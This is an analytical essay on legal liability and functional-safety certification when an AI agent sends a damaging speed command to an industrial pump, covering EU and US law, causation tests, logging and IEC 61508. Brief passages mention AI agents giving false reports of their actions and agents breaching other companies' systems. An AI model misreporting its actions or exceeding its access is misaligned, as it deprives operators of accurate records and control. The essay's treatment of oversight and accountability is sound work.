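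The Washington State Legislature's *Management of change*, a state version of the rule, lists what an employer must consider before making a change:

- its technical basis
- its effect on safety and health
- any new operating procedures
- the time it needs
- who has to authorise it

Giving an agent control of a pump is clearly a change in technology. A model update is harder to classify because the rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which OSHA defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. If the specification requires only a hosted language model, almost any new version satisfies it, and the plant could skip the procedure for nearly every update. A careful operator would write a stricter specification that lists commands the model must handle correctly, and would then have to test each version before calling it a replacement in kind.

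These rules protect workers, so a company whose equipment is damaged usually can't claim compensation just because someone violated the rules. The classic English case is *Gorris v Scott* (1874), in which a shipowner carried sheep without the pens that animal disease rules required, and the sea washed the sheep overboard. The sheep's owner lost the claim because the rules were meant to prevent infection, not drowning. American courts apply a similar limit.

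A breach can still be useful evidence of carelessness, because the same precaution often protects people and machines. Isolating the pump, for example, would protect a maintenance worker from injury and the pump from a bad command.

### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer to a written standard of care for agents, but it will probably cover few industrial plants. It places duties on "deployers", which are organisations that use AI systems in their work, if the system is high-risk. The most relevant high-risk category for a plant is critical infrastructure, since the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) took machinery out of the Act's direct regime. This 2026 amendment also postponed the duties for critical infrastructure from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

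An agent already in service on that date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amendment doesn't settle whether replacing the model inside an agent counts as a significant design change.

The European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, an infrastructure system has to meet three conditions:

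- it is intended as a safety component
- it helps to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity
- its deployer is an organisation that the state has designated as a "critical entity"

A paint factory would not meet the second condition. A designated water company would meet the last two, so the remaining question would be whether its pump agent is a safety component.

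Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. An agent that adjusts pump speeds to save energy has no protective purpose, but its failure could be dangerous. The amendment excludes AI used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation, unless its failure would endanger "health and safety". Unlike the definition, that exception doesn't mention property, so an agent that could wreck a pump but couldn't hurt anybody may fall outside the high-risk rules.

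The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page based on its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classifies an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network as high-risk. It does the same for a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights, but not for AI that forecasts electricity demand. Of these examples, the traffic system is most like a pump agent because it acts on what it measures, but it also protects road users. The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

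If the agent is high-risk under the EU AI Act, the deployer's duties resemble the precautions a careful operator would take anyway. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if following the instructions may create a risk of the kind the Act covers.

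The deployer must also make sure the input data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, to the extent that the deployer controls that data. In the pump case, data on pump speeds without valve positions would arguably fail this test.

Deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. That minimum may be too short for a dispute over equipment, because a bearing can take longer to wear out and Siemens' Austrian terms allow claims for two years after the event.

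### Is human approval a real safeguard?

Having a worker approve every command may not be enough to meet the operator's duty of care, because the worker may rely too much on the system's output. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* says that overseers must be able to remain aware of this tendency, called "automation bias", and to override the system and stop it safely.

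Awareness of automation bias may not help operators much. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it were more likely to miss the event than students who had only the gauges. They also followed the aid's wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review found that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

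The law also divides responsibility for the problem unevenly between the companies that provide AI systems and those that deploy them. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) calls this division "asymmetric". In the pump case, the integrator would probably design the approval screen, and the operator would employ the person who had to use it.

The number of commands makes approval harder still. Suppose an agent proposes 400 commands in an eight-hour shift. A worker with no other tasks would have 72 seconds for each. If 2 percent are wrong, as with the best models in Hofmann and colleagues' test, the shift includes 8 bad commands and 392 good ones. Suppose the worker catches 70 percent of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the good ones:

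- bad commands approved: 8 × 0.3 = 2.4
- bad commands rejected: 8 × 0.7 = 5.6
- good commands rejected: 392 × 0.05 = 19.6

On average, more than two bad commands still reach the plant every shift. Nearly four in five rejections are mistakes, so the worker would have reason to become less suspicious over time.

Even unlimited time wouldn't help a worker who lacks the right information. The proof by Taukoor and colleagues also applies to a worker whose screen shows only "set pump to 90 percent". If the worker happens to know from the shift handover that the valve is shut, the handover is the safeguard.

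A worker who approves hundreds of commands a day has control only if they can see the machine's current state, have time to think, understand what each command will do and are free to refuse. Few plants could meet those conditions 400 times a shift. It makes more sense to let the agent make small changes within fixed limits and send only the few unusual commands to a person. Stop commands shouldn't wait for approval when the water in a pump can boil within six minutes.

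An operator that relies on approval should also be able to prove that the approval was genuine. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, argues that an organisation chart isn't enough and calls for a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for intervening, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

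### The person who clicked and the company that gave access

The "liability sink" that Porter and colleagues discuss resembles the "moral crumple zone" that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person operating a technology takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology, even if that person had little control. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

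Something similar could happen between companies in the pump case. An employer is usually responsible for its employees' carelessness at work, so if a control-room worker approved the command too hastily, the integrator could use that mistake to reduce the damages it owes the plant operator. An approval button costs the integrator little to add and could save it hundreds of thousands of euros. A court should therefore ask who designed the screen and whether it showed the valve's position before deciding how much the worker's approval should reduce the damages.

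The opposite view is that the company that gives an agent access should answer for what the agent does with it. The plant operator chose to let software control its pump and expected to profit from that decision. It also knew more about the plant than any supplier, and it could have withdrawn the agent's credential at any time. The operator may have been what economists call the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. CISA supports a version of this view in its guidance, which states that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety.

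This argument is convincing if the operator knew how much access the agent had and could easily have limited it. It is weaker if the integrator set up a plant-wide credential without explaining what the agent could change. If responsibility depends on who granted access, the integrator could also be responsible, since it usually configures the credential.

In the pump case, both companies left out an easy precaution. The integrator connected an agent that could speed up the pump without information on whether the valve was open, and the operator left the pump under power with the valve shut. A court could reasonably divide the blame about equally. In England, a few percentage points either way would make little difference to an uncapped claim. In Texas, the operator would recover 575,000 euros if it were 50 percent to blame and nothing at 51 percent.

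## Can a defendant blame the AI, and how is the cause proved?

California bars an integrator or model developer facing a claim over the pump from arguing that the agent chose the speed by itself and so no company is to blame. The same argument is weak in England. Defendants do better to argue that nobody could have foreseen the command, or that the pump would have failed whatever they did. The outcome then depends heavily on records of what the agent received and sent.

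### The defence that the AI acted alone

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considered this problem in its July 2026 statement on English law. As Whittaker explains, AI is not a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for it. Vicarious liability makes one party answer for another's wrong, as an employer does for a careless employee. The plant operator therefore can't treat the agent as the integrator's employee. The operator must show that a company or one of its staff was careless, for example in deciding what data the agent would receive.

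A few duties are stricter. For example, an employer can't escape liability by blaming a supplier's AI, because its duty to provide a safe system of work is "non-delegable". That would help an injured maintenance worker, but not a plant operator suing over damage to its own pump.

According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Giving an agent more autonomy can therefore increase a company's exposure to liability. But the developer of a general-purpose model will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm, so on the taskforce's view the pump's integrator is more exposed than the model developer.

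Mills & Reeve note that the taskforce's statement is non-binding and that the taskforce tells readers not to rely on it for particular circumstances. Mishcon de Reya still expects judges to find it persuasive because few AI cases have reached the English courts (*AI and liability*, 2026).

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), known as AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm (California Civil Code, section 1714.46). Its definition of AI includes systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs that can influence a physical environment, which fits the pump's agent well. The ban would apply to the model developer and the integrator, and to the plant operator if a neighbour sued it.

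The law firm Baker Botts calls AB 316's ban "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The integrator couldn't argue that the agent acted on its own, but it could argue that no competent integrator would have expected the command, or that the plant should have cut the pump's power. The ban therefore matters most when a defendant has no other argument.

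### The negligence case against the suppliers

American courts divide a negligence claim into five elements. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) explains that foreseeability can matter to three of them: duty, breach and proximate cause.

| Element | Who usually decides | Question about the integrator |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Judge | Did it have to take care to protect this plant's equipment? |
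| Breach | Jury | Did it take reasonable precautions against foreseeable risks? |
| Factual cause | Jury | Would the pump have survived if it had? |
| Proximate cause | Jury | Was this the general kind of harm that made its conduct risky? |
| Damage | Jury | What did the plant lose? |

The integrator knew the plant, so it would struggle to deny that damage to the pumps was foreseeable. The model developer has a better chance of showing that it owed no duty. Most states consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists, and many of them look closely at the claimant's particular injury. Arizona and Wisconsin leave foreseeability to the later stages, so the same claim against a developer might end early in one state and reach a jury in another.

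In England, the taskforce uses the example of AI that reads medical scans. According to *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026), the application's developer may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely to occur, be hard for radiologists to detect, and cause harm. The pump's integrator is in a similar position. A control-room worker whose screen shows only the pump's speed can spot a change in the wrong direction but can't tell that a valve is shut.

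A supplier can sometimes meet its duty by giving a warning. The taskforce cites *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), in which Canada's Supreme Court held the maker of a breast implant liable for not adequately warning surgeons that it could rupture. A manufacturer may warn an intermediary expert, such as a surgeon, instead of the user, but the warning has to leave that expert knowing roughly as much about the risk as the manufacturer does.

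On that reasoning, a model developer could warn integrators instead of every plant. A general notice that outputs may be wrong would be of little use to an integrator. If the developer instead disclosed that the model sometimes reverses the sign of a requested change, and included test results, the integrator could add a check. An integrator that didn't add one would find it harder to blame the developer. But a developer that looks for such faults also creates evidence against itself. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks.

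Defendants may also argue that someone else's later act broke the chain of causation. The agent's own decision probably doesn't break it. The taskforce compares autonomous AI to a child, whose acts usually don't break the chain even when they are deliberate. Shutting a valve for maintenance is routine, so it is more likely to reduce the plant operator's damages than to defeat its claim.

The taskforce thinks developers and deployers are unlikely to be liable when a hacker or other bad actor misuses an AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the company could and should have prevented the misuse. An integrator that let anyone on the internet send instructions to the pump's agent could fall within the second exception.

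### Is unpredictable behaviour foreseeable?

A company shouldn't escape liability because of a risk that it engineered. It seems hard to expect a reasonable person to predict what a model will do when even the people who built it can't, but Abungu argues that developers chose this unpredictability. They make "abstraction choices" that favour accuracy and efficiency over models that people can interpret and predict, and they give up direct control so that agents can work independently.

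Abungu proposes that courts treat injuries to people by autonomous agents as a foreseeable category of harm, whether they result from misalignment, malfunction or misuse. Juries would still examine the details when deciding breach and proximate cause. The proposal covers only personal injury, which Abungu considers more deserving of protection than economic loss. The point about design choices also applies to equipment damage, but a court may be less willing to relax its rules for a business that could have insured the equipment.

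English law already partly supports this view. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), post office workers left an open manhole in Edinburgh surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, so the House of Lords allowed the claim. Similarly, the pump's owner should only have to prove that a bad speed command could foreseeably overheat a pump, not that the integrator could have predicted the number 90.

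Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta breached other companies' computer systems in 2026, and that more such incidents would make it easier to argue that breaches were foreseeable. Those incidents involved hacking, so the test results on sign errors and missing machine state are better evidence of what an integrator should expect in a plant.

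Even reasonable care can't remove every error, and Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is therefore an adequate framework. Suppose an integrator tests an agent on 3,000 realistic commands and finds no errors. By a standard statistical rule, it can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 3 in 3,000, or 1 in 1,000. At 400 commands a shift, a rate just below that limit would still produce a wrong command every two or three shifts. If the integrator had done everything a careful company would do, the plant operator would bear the loss.

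For the pump, though, reasonable care also includes the safeguards between the model and the machine. A cheap interlock would have blocked the command however the model behaved, so the model's unpredictability doesn't excuse the integrator for leaving it out. Hawthorne's problem is more serious when no cheap safeguard exists, as with gradual wear.

Some lawyers would go beyond negligence and impose strict liability on AI developers. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks American courts are unlikely to do so under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Juries might be tougher in practice, and Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that they may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. That would be partly hindsight, since juries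 are supposed to judge a company by what it knew or should have known before the accident.

### Which records show what happened

No single log covers the whole path from the model to the pump, and different companies hold different parts of the record.

| Record | What it could show | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's full input, including its standing instructions and plant data | Whether the agent knew about the valve | Integrator or plant operator |
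| The model version requested and the version used | Whether the model had changed since testing | Integrator and model developer |
| Tool calls and responses | What the agent asked for and what came back | Integrator or plant operator |
| Permissions and approvals | Who let the agent change the speed | Plant operator |
| PLC and drive logs | When the setpoint arrived, and the motor's speed and power | Plant operator |
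| Maintenance permits | When staff shut the valve | Plant operator |

For the pump, the full input is the most important of these because it would show that the valve's state was missing. Research tools can already capture it. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a testing system that saves the model's full input before each call, along with every tool definition and tool call. The system also records both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reports, because the model behind a name may change.

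Investigators should establish what the agent did before trying to explain why. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) takes this approach with OpenClaw, an AI agent whose session files give each tool call an identifier that links it to its result. A call that appears in other logs but not in the session file can indicate tampering. In a plant, an investigator can also compare the agent's tool calls with the PLC's log. If the agent reported slowing the pump but the PLC received no new setpoint, the report was false, like the false reports in Joo and Kim's trial.

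Asking the model afterwards why it chose 90 percent is a poor substitute for re-running the decision on the same recorded inputs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes between the two. When asked later, the model invents an explanation as new text, which may be plausible whether or not it is true.

### Why a rerun may give a different answer

Even with complete records, an expert may be unable to reproduce the command. A nondeterministic model can return different outputs for the same input, and a hosted model may have changed since the incident. *NovaFabric* (2026) notes that model weights and request routing change without notice. The plant will also have changed by the time an expert arrives, and the valve will probably be open again.

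*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of rerun. A "live" rerun uses the real systems as they are now, which gives different results and could destroy another pump. A "mock" rerun gives the model the recorded tool outputs, so it tests the decision without affecting the plant.

A single rerun proves little either way. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, developed a better method using a retailer's simulated back office. They asked 13 AI models to pick one step in each of 62 failed runs and propose a different action. They restored the exact state before that step, inserted the new action, and let the original agent continue from there five times. They then did the same with the agent's original action as a placebo, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try without help. The score was the success rate with the new action minus the rate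 with the placebo.

The best model scored 51.3 percentage points, and no model could repair 5 of the 62 failures. When a strong model had to change the last step instead of choosing which step to change, its score fell by 17.1 points. An investigator of the pump should also look beyond the final command, because an earlier decision, such as leaving out the valve data, may have mattered more. However, the method finds a change that would have prevented the failure, which need not be the original cause, and it requires a simulation that can return to exactly the same state.

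### The "but for" test

A claimant usually has to prove that the damage would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. In civil cases, they must show that this is more likely than not. Whittaker reports that the taskforce generally sees no particular difficulty in applying this test to AI. Mandagere adds that experts can fill some gaps in the evidence with experiments.

Suppose an expert gives the same model version the pump agent's recorded input 200 times, and then another 200 times with the words "discharge valve closed" added. Let p be the share of runs in which the agent raises the speed on the original input, and q the share with the valve data. If adding the data never causes a bad command that wouldn't otherwise have happened, the probability that it would have prevented this one is:

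(p − q) / p

| Result of the experiment | p | q | Probability that the valve data would have saved the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent usually raises the speed, but rarely with the valve data | 98% | 3% | 97% |
| The agent rarely raises the speed in either case | 10% | 6% | 40% |

The plant operator would meet the test with the first result but not the second, even though the valve data would have cut the risk from 10 to 6 percent. The probability that the carelessness caused the damage exceeds 50 percent only if the carelessness more than doubled the risk. English judges have used a similar "doubling of risk" test in some disease cases but have warned against relying too heavily on statistics.

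The second result is plausible for some agents, since models in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulations sometimes made bad proposals even when they had the relevant reading. If the pump's agent would probably have ignored the valve data too, the integrator's failure to supply that data didn't cause the damage, but the missing interlock still did, because an interlock works regardless of what the agent decides.

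### When several companies contributed

The "but for" test can be met even though the pump accident had several causes. If valve data and an interlock would each have saved the pump on its own, then leaving out either one was a "but for" cause of the damage.

English law has a separate rule, material contribution to damage, for cases where several wrongdoers together caused the harm but no single one was necessary. The taskforce's example, described in *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026), involves two waste plants, one run only by people and the other by an AI system. Both plants negligently discharge equal amounts of waste into a river, and together they push the pollution above a threshold.

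The example doesn't quite show why the rule is needed, because if neither discharge would have crossed the threshold alone, each was necessary and the ordinary test would already treat both plants as causes. The rule is useful when there is a third plant. Suppose the threshold is 100 units and three plants each discharge 60. Any two would cross it, so each operator could argue that the river would have been polluted even without its waste. Under the material contribution rule, none of the three can escape liability this way.

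In a factory, the rule might help with gradual wear. If three suppliers carelessly let their software overload the same bearing, and the software from any two would have been enough to ruin it, the plant operator could claim against all three.

English courts have gone further in a few cases. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer it causes. Scientists couldn't identify which exposure was responsible, so the House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. The taskforce suggests that the opacity of AI might also lead a court to treat causation differently. This seems unlikely to help with the pump, because courts have kept the *Fairchild* exception narrow and an expert can test the agent's behaviour.

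### Missing records and inferences from the accident

If a defendant should have kept a record and didn't, an English court may judge the claimant's evidence more generously. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), an employer had failed to measure the noise on its ships, and the Court of Appeal wouldn't let it benefit from the lack of measurements. According to Mandagere, the taskforce suggests a similar approach where an application's developer should have made sure certain inputs were recorded. The pump's owner could use this argument against an integrator that failed to log the agent's input, but not if the owner's own staff had deleted the log.

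American federal courts can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it, but only if that party destroyed it to keep it from the other side. A plant operator should therefore write to its suppliers straight after an accident and ask them to preserve their records before they are routinely deleted.

A court can infer negligence from the accident itself if the defendant controlled what caused it and such accidents don't normally happen when people take care. Law professor Anat Lior gave Axios the example of an autonomous car that runs a red light. A court could infer fault without examining the car's software.

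Ramakrishnan proposes a similar "malfunction doctrine" for models. It would let a claimant put the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model's behaviour clearly violated legitimate expectations of safe performance, or closely resembled a crime or intentional wrong.

Neither idea fits the pump well. The plant operator controlled the valve and the power, the integrator controlled the agent's configuration, and the developer controlled the model, so the accident suggests that somebody was careless without showing who. The agent's command was also reasonable given the information it had, so it is hard to call that a malfunction. Lior's approach would work better if the agent had plainly disobeyed an instruction to keep the pump below 80 percent.

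### Help with evidence under the EU directive

Articles 9 and 10 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) make defective product claims easier to prove. Once a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, Article 9 requires the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also order the defendant to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which would matter if the evidence included thousands of lines of agent logs. Defendants can also obtain evidence from claimants if they show they need it.

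Article 10 leaves the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but provides several presumptions:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances caused the damage | The product was defective |
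| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption suits AI particularly well because it applies especially when technical or scientific complexity makes proof difficult. The defendant can rebut any of the presumptions.

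A burned maintenance worker could use all of these rules. The plant operator can't use them to claim for its own pump, because they support only claims under the directive, which a company can't bring on its own behalf. It has to rely on national court procedure instead. American discovery is broad, and English courts can order a party to disclose documents that harm its own case. German courts can order a party to produce particular documents but have no general discovery, so a German plant operator has the most reason to negotiate a contractual right to its suppliers' logs.

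### Sharing the bill between defendants

When several companies are liable for the same damage in England, the claimant can generally collect the full amount from any of them. The company that pays can then seek a share from the others under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. The court decides what share is fair, considering each company's responsibility. In Texas, by contrast, a defendant normally has to pay more than its own share only if it is over 50 percent responsible.

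*Acting with AI* (2026) lists foreseeability, control, authorisation, reliance and deviation as factors already familiar to tort law that matter for agents. To set the shares in the pump case, a court would need to ask whether each company could have foreseen the accident, who could stop the agent, who gave it access, who depended on whose work, and whether the agent departed from its assigned task.

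In English law, a liability cap that the claimant agreed to before the damage also limits contribution claims. If the plant's contract with the integrator caps the integrator's liability at 60,000 euros, another defendant can recover no more than that from the integrator under the Act. The defendant would need a separate contractual indemnity from the integrator to recover more.

### Two sets of logs for the same pump

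The agent never received the valve's state, but the records could explain this in ways that point to different companies.

Suppose the plant operator had asked the integrator to include open maintenance permits in the agent's input. The permit system shows that staff opened a permit for the valve at 07:10. The agent's input at 10:42 contains no permit data, and its tool call sets the speed to 90 percent. The PLC receives the setpoint one second later. The agent runs the model version the integrator tested, and the expert's experiment gives the 98 and 3 percent results above.

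These logs are evidence against the integrator, which left out data that the plant operator had asked for and that would very probably have saved the pump. The model developer has a strong defence, because its model did what most people would have expected given the same information. If an English court found the plant operator 40 percent to blame for leaving the pump under power, the integrator would again owe 690,000 euros without a cap, or 60,000 under the capped contract.

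Suppose instead that the plant operator never asked for permit data, and the integrator told the agent never to raise the speed without confirmation that the valve was open. In March the integrator tested the agent 200 times without confirming that the valve was open, and each time the agent asked a worker to check. The June accident log contains the same instruction and the same requested model name, but the provider reports a different version. When an expert reruns the June input on the new version, the agent raises the speed in 170 of 200 attempts.

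This evidence points to the model developer, since the pump would probably have survived if the developer hadn't changed the model. But that proves only factual cause. The plant operator would still have to show that the developer owed it a duty and was careless, perhaps by replacing the model without notice or adequate testing despite knowing that customers used it to control machines. The developer would reply that the integrator should have locked the model version and fitted an interlock instead of relying on a written instruction.

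If an English court held both suppliers liable and again put 40 percent of the blame on the plant operator, the operator could collect 690,000 euros from the developer, which has no contract with the plant to cap its liability. If the court considered the two suppliers equally responsible, the integrator's share would be 345,000 euros, but its cap would limit its contribution to 60,000, and the developer would bear the remaining 630,000.

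The plant operator's claim against the developer would depend on a few hundred test results and a version number. If the integrator had discarded its March tests and the developer had retired the old version, nobody could show that the update had made a difference. The operator would probably have only its claim against the integrator, which is capped at 60,000 euros.

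## What does IEC 61508 certify, and can it cover a nondeterministic model?

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for producing the evidence a plant needs before it relies on an electrical, electronic or programmable system for safety. This evidence must be much stronger than the few hundred test runs that may be enough to establish what caused one accident. The standard grades safety functions by four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the most demanding. Some components built by machine learning can meet the standard, but there is no accepted way yet to qualify a large language model for a safety function.

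### What a certificate covers

The standard deals with individual safety functions. Suppose the plant in the pump case had installed one that stops the motor within five seconds if the flow through the pump falls below a set minimum. This function needs a flow sensor, a controller to compare the reading with the minimum, and a contactor (a heavy switch that cuts the motor's power). The SIL applies to all three working together.

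The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes the standard but doesn't certify anything itself, according to its *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the next edition's first part. Independent bodies issue the certifications. According to Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), bodies such as Germany's TÜVs often assess components that manufacturers can then reuse in many industries. The draft also states that a component alone never gets a final safety integrity level (SIL), because the level belongs to the complete function.

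Simple arithmetic shows why. If a part fails dangerously and undetected at a rate λ per hour, and workers test it every T hours, the average probability that it is already broken when needed is about:

λ × T / 2

A flow sensor with a rate of one failure per million hours and a yearly test (every 8,760 hours) has a probability of about 0.0044 of failing on demand. If the contactor fails half as often (0.0022) and the controller adds 0.0001, the total for the whole function is about 0.0067, or one failure in 150 demands. That is in the range for SIL 2, even if the controller itself is certified as suitable for SIL 3.

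Certifiers also examine how engineers developed the function. They look for a hazard analysis, written requirements traceable to the tests, and controls on later changes. The people who check the work need some independence from those who did it.

A certificate for the pump's controller therefore wouldn't cover the agent's choice of speed or the plant as a whole, where the real problem was the missing low-flow function.

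### Random and systematic failures

A random failure happens when hardware wears out or breaks at an unpredictable moment. Engineers can't say when a particular contactor will weld itself shut, but they can estimate how often this happens across thousands of contactors. The formula above uses such rates.

A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design, the software, the instructions or the way people use the system. It happens again whenever the same conditions recur, until somebody changes the design or procedure. Software doesn't wear out, so its failures are systematic. The missing valve reading in the pump case is a systematic fault too.

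The difference between random and systematic faults matters most when engineers add a backup. If two sensors each fail randomly once in 100 demands, and their failures are independent, both will fail on about one demand in 10,000. Using two copies of the same AI model gives no such benefit against a systematic fault. If neither copy receives the valve's position, both are likely to approve 90 percent.

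According to IEC's draft, the probability of systematic failures generally can't be quantified. A developer can still claim the target failure rate for a safety function by meeting all the standard's requirements. For software, a SIL therefore rests largely on confidence in good engineering practice, and a claim of "one failure in 1,000 demands" doesn't mean anybody has measured that rate.

### The four levels

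IEC 61508 sets separate targets for functions that act rarely and functions that act often or all the time. A function is low-demand if the plant needs it no more than once a year.

| Level | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure when needed | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |
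| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |

The limits at the top of the table are also the best a single system can claim, because the IEC considers them the most that complex electronic systems can currently achieve.

An AI agent can move an existing function from the left-hand column to the right-hand one. Suppose that before the agent is connected, the low-flow function faces a demand once every ten years. At 0.0067 failures per demand, it would fail to protect the pump about once in 1,500 years. If the agent then sends a dangerous speed once a month, nearly every hidden fault in the sensor or contactor would meet a demand before the yearly test found it, so the pump would lose its protection about once in 75 years. The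 same hardware, with around 1.5 dangerous failures per million hours, would meet only SIL 1 in the right-hand column. A plant that connects an agent should recalculate these numbers even if it hasn't changed the safety function.

### Does the standard protect equipment?

IEC 61508 mainly concerns people and the environment, but the 2010 edition's definition of harm includes damage to property. The 2025 draft says companies could also use the standard for systems that protect equipment or products, since a failure can have serious economic consequences. The owner of the hypothetical pump could therefore have specified a SIL for its low-flow function even if nobody entered the pump room.

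The standard didn't require it to. IEC 61508 doesn't set the level for any particular function, and it doesn't cover a lone system whose required reliability is below SIL 1. For equipment, the choice can be financial. If a shut valve would otherwise cost the plant 1.15 million euros once every ten years, the average loss is 115,000 euros a year. A SIL 1 function that fails once in 20 demands would cut that to 5,750 euros, and the SIL 2 function above would cut it to about 770. The SIL 1 function saves over 109,000 euros a year and moving to SIL 2 saves only about 5,000 more, so a well-maintained SIL 1 trip may be the sensible choice.

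### Nondeterministic, unpredictable and unverifiable

Nondeterminism, unpredictability and unverifiability are different properties, but people often mix them up when they object that a language model can't be certified because it is nondeterministic. A system is nondeterministic if the same input can produce different outputs. It is unpredictable if nobody can work out its output without running it. It is unverifiable if nobody can show, with enough confidence for the job, that its outputs will meet the safety requirement.

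| System | Same input, different outputs? | Output predictable without running it? | Can engineers show that it stays within safe limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formula that calculates pump speed from flow | No | Yes | Yes |
| A program that picks a random speed between 40 and 60 percent | Yes | No | Yes, if that whole range is safe |
| A language model with repeatable output | No | No | Not with known methods |
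| A language model with ordinary sampling | Yes | No | Not with known methods |

Randomness alone does not prevent certification. An engineer can read the few lines of the random speed program and confirm that it never runs the pump above 60 percent speed, and IEC 61508 has always dealt with hardware that fails at random.

A technical report by ISO and IEC, TR 5469:2024, makes a related point. India adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It notes that AI outputs often look probabilistic although the underlying algorithm is deterministic, because the environment is too complex for anyone to foresee how the model will react to all of it. It also gives reasons why the usual methods of checking software work poorly on trained models:

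- The training data takes the place of a written specification, so there is no list of intended behaviours to check one by one.
- Engineers can't isolate the effect of training examples that they added to deal with one danger, and those examples may weaken the model's handling of another.
- The structure of the model doesn't match the structure of the problem, so tests designed to cover every part of the code reveal little.

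Nuclear plant software shows how software can be verified when these problems are absent. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how Framatome produces programs that can shut down a reactor. Engineers draw a diagram from more than 100 types of approved function block, such as adders and switches. One program translates the diagram into C code. A second program, which shares no code with the first, checks that every block and connection in the diagram appears in the C code and that the blocks run in a valid order. A compiler then turns the C code into machine code, using transformations with a computer-checked proof that they preserve the program's meaning.

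This work falls under nuclear standards, which are stricter than most factories need. The proof also doesn't cover some parts of the compiler, and the diagram itself may be wrong. If the engineers had forgotten about shut valves, a perfect translation would still have produced a program that wrecks pumps. But other people can at least read the diagram and find the omission, whereas a language model has no equivalent diagram to check.

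### Why the same prompt can produce different commands

A language model writes its output in small pieces called tokens. At each step it gives every possible token a score, and software converts the scores into probabilities. If z is a token's score and T is a setting called the temperature, the probability of token i is:

exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

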